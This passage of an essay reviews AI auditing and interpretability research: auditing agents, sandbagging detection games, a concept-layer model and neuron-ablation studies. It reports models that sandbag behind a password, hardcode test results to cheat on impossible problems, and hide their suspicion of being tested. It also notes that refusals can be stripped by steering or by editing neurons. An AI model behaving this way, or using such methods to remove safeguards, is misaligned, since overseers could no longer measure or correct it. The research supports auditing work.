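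Honesty steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, did so badly partly because it produced false confessions, which the agents investigated instead of the model's real faults.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A modular network might produce more such hints, but an auditor would still have to work out what they meant, so making a network easier to read may improve audits less than expected.

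Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They also warn that they added each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which tends to leave readable traces. A flaw that emerged gradually during training could be harder to find.

### Restoring a hidden ability

Auditors also need to know whether a model is sandbagging, which means hiding what it can do. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners made five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

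The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. Classifiers trained to detect deception from activations flagged one sandbagger, but they also gave false alarms on the distracting habits. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, the team got two of the five right, still worse than guessing.

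But fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. This fine-tuning was less useful for detection because it sometimes improved the honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use it to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

Fine-tuning helps the auditor here, though it usually helps the attacker. A password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging by a model that has its own reasons to hide an ability. Still, an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could become may not have to locate anything inside it.

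### Building the explanation into the model

All these tools are meant to explain a finished model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model trained to be explainable from the start. The model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has eight billion parameters and no blocks reserved for particular subjects. An extra layer just before the output splits the network's internal state into concepts. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

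The design lets a user trace an output in three ways. The first is through concepts. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the score of a token y is exactly

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y), summed over the concepts c

where φ_c(y) is what concept c contributes and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "vaccine" scores 6.0, of which "virology" contributes 3.5, "public health" 1.5 and the remainder 1.0. Removing the virology concept at this layer would lower the score to 2.5, and the user can work this out without running the model again.

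The second way uses a program that replaces one input token with a marker meaning "missing" and measures how much the score changes. This test can mislead in most language models because they weren't trained on text with gaps. Steerling was trained to fill in such gaps, so inputs with gaps resemble its training data.

The third way is to retrieve the training documents whose representations in the model are most similar to that of its output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this similarity doesn't show that the documents influenced the output. A search starting from an output about a chocolate omelette might again find only recipes.

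Over a thousandfold range of training computing power, models with the concept layer performed slightly worse than models without it, and the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unexplained remainder. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, need at least 100 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability.

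However, the exact sum explains only the last step, not how the rest of the network arrived at "virology", and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable. They also note that a concept can contain more information than its name suggests. For example, one called "sports" might contain information about gender.

Goals are a harder case. Most of the concepts given as examples are subjects, such as state elections, or styles, such as sarcasm. A motive like pleasing reward models might have no entry in the library. Its effects would then appear in the remainder or under harmless-sounding names such as "chocolate", which is roughly how the sparse autoencoders failed in the repeated audit.

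Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining. This is convenient for the operator of a hosted model, but anyone who holds the weights has the same control and a list of concept names to search. If one concept contributes strongly to refusals, they could turn it down, though the labels would save little work because refusals are already easy to remove. Turning down "virology" before publishing the weights wouldn't keep the knowledge from downloaders, because it would remain in the layers below and they could turn the concept back up.

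### Knowledge that can be read but not cut out

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested whether knowledge that is easy to read in a network is also easy to remove. They used three open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and compared four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, with four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

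A simple classifier could tell from the activations which subject group a question belonged to more than 85% of the time, so the subjects were readable. To see whether they were also separable, the researchers measured each neuron's average activation M on each category and calculated its share:

share of category d = M_d ÷ (sum of M over all four categories)

A neuron with no preference among the four categories has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron whose average activations are 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a largest share of 0.7. The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons that most favoured one category, measured the damage to all four, and subtracted the damage from switching off the same number of random neurons.

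| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 0.6 | None of 939,008 | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the chosen category | 12 to 18 points of accuracy | Error up by 1.8 to 3.4 |
| Average damage to the others | 3 to 8 points of accuracy | About zero |

An increase of 1.8 in this error means the model typically gives the correct token about a sixth of its former probability. The most extreme case was Mistral, where switching off the Chinese neurons raised the error by 8.58 on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

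Armstrong and colleagues conclude that separable groups of neurons form only where categories of training text share few tokens. Chinese and English share few tokens, so they train largely different neurons. Biology and physics questions use much of the same English, so they train mostly the same neurons. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train any models to test it, and they measured the two kinds of category differently, using accuracy on exam questions for one and error on running text for the other.

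The subjects were also partly separable. The ranges the paper reports imply that, in one model, the chosen subject suffered at least 3.9 times as much damage as the others, although the paper calls the damage flat across subjects and gives 2.4 times as the maximum. Other methods have separated subjects better. Zhou and colleagues found neurons specialised by subject in mixtures of experts, and SCALPEL disabled single abilities in a dense model by changing a few directions instead of whole neurons. Gradient routing can separate virology from other English text because the developer supplies the division that the tokens lack. So subjects are hard to remove from these models neuron by neuron, but a better method or different training can make it easier.

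Even a cleanly separated part can do more than its name suggests. Switching off the code neurons lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, even though the problems are in English. An auditor who relied on the label "code" would not have expected this, and a developer who deleted the part would have removed much of the model's ability to do arithmetic.

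### Does better inspection make removal easier?

The subject results show that knowledge can be readable without being easy to remove. In dense models, an attacker can disable refusals by changing one neuron, even though an auditor can learn almost nothing from that neuron. Readability and removability can therefore vary independently, so a developer might in principle make what a model has learned easier to read without making it easier to remove.

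But a classifier that recognises biology questions is a weak form of inspection, because it shows that the information is present even if the model never uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that such classifiers, sparse autoencoders and even tests that intervene on a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. An auditor should at least check that a method finds less in a random network than in the real one.

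An auditor needs stronger evidence to show that something inside the model causes its behaviour, and usually gets it by changing that thing and watching what happens. Anthropic's researchers did this when they switched the reward-model features on and off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did it while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the model's activations and fed the difference back into the model, which changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. Anyone with the same access could make the same changes for other purposes. So even in a model with no modules, getting better at proving what causes a behaviour also brings an auditor closer to a tool for altering it.

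This may not add much to what attackers can already do by fine-tuning, especially since the steering was unreliable. But it does mean that good interpretability research can help both auditors and attackers even when a model has no modules, much as labels for experts and weight-sparse circuits could.

### What interpretability teams now expect

Auditors would have little use for modules if researchers could explain dense models completely, but two leading teams no longer make that their main aim. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team found this difficult and has turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is finding it easier to translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, but the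 team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

Lindsey's reasons also suggest that black-box tools may become less effective than they were in AuditBench. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their answers may reveal less. There is already some evidence of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 tests. On ten of the tests, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, it never said so. If models' answers continue to reveal less, auditors will depend more on inspecting their internals, and a readable structure will be more useful to them.

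Some researchers are more optimistic about dense models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known unreadable neurons, which were in an early image model called InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

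The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, auditors can read the neurons of existing models directly, and there is much less reason to build models designed to be readable. Auditors still might not be able to find a model's goal, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

### The missing comparison

None of these exercises gave auditors a modular and a dense version of the same model, and none measured both auditing and the removal of safeguards on a single model. Studies have compared the readability of parts in sparse networks and mixtures of experts with that of parts in dense models, but AuditBench shows that readable evidence doesn't always lead to a successful audit.

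AuditBench also suggests how to make the comparison. Researchers could train a modular and a dense model of equal ability, give both the same hidden behaviours and the same refusals, and let the same agents investigate each with a fixed budget. A second group would try to strip the refusals from both, by fine-tuning and by excision. Comparing the effort each group needed on the two models would give the auditor's and the attacker's ratios directly.

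The hidden behaviours would have to be in the training data from the start, because adding them later by fine-tuning the whole network, as in AuditBench, might spread them across the modules regardless of the design. Researchers would therefore have to train at least two models from scratch, and models small enough to train cheaply may be too weak to have hidden behaviours worth studying.
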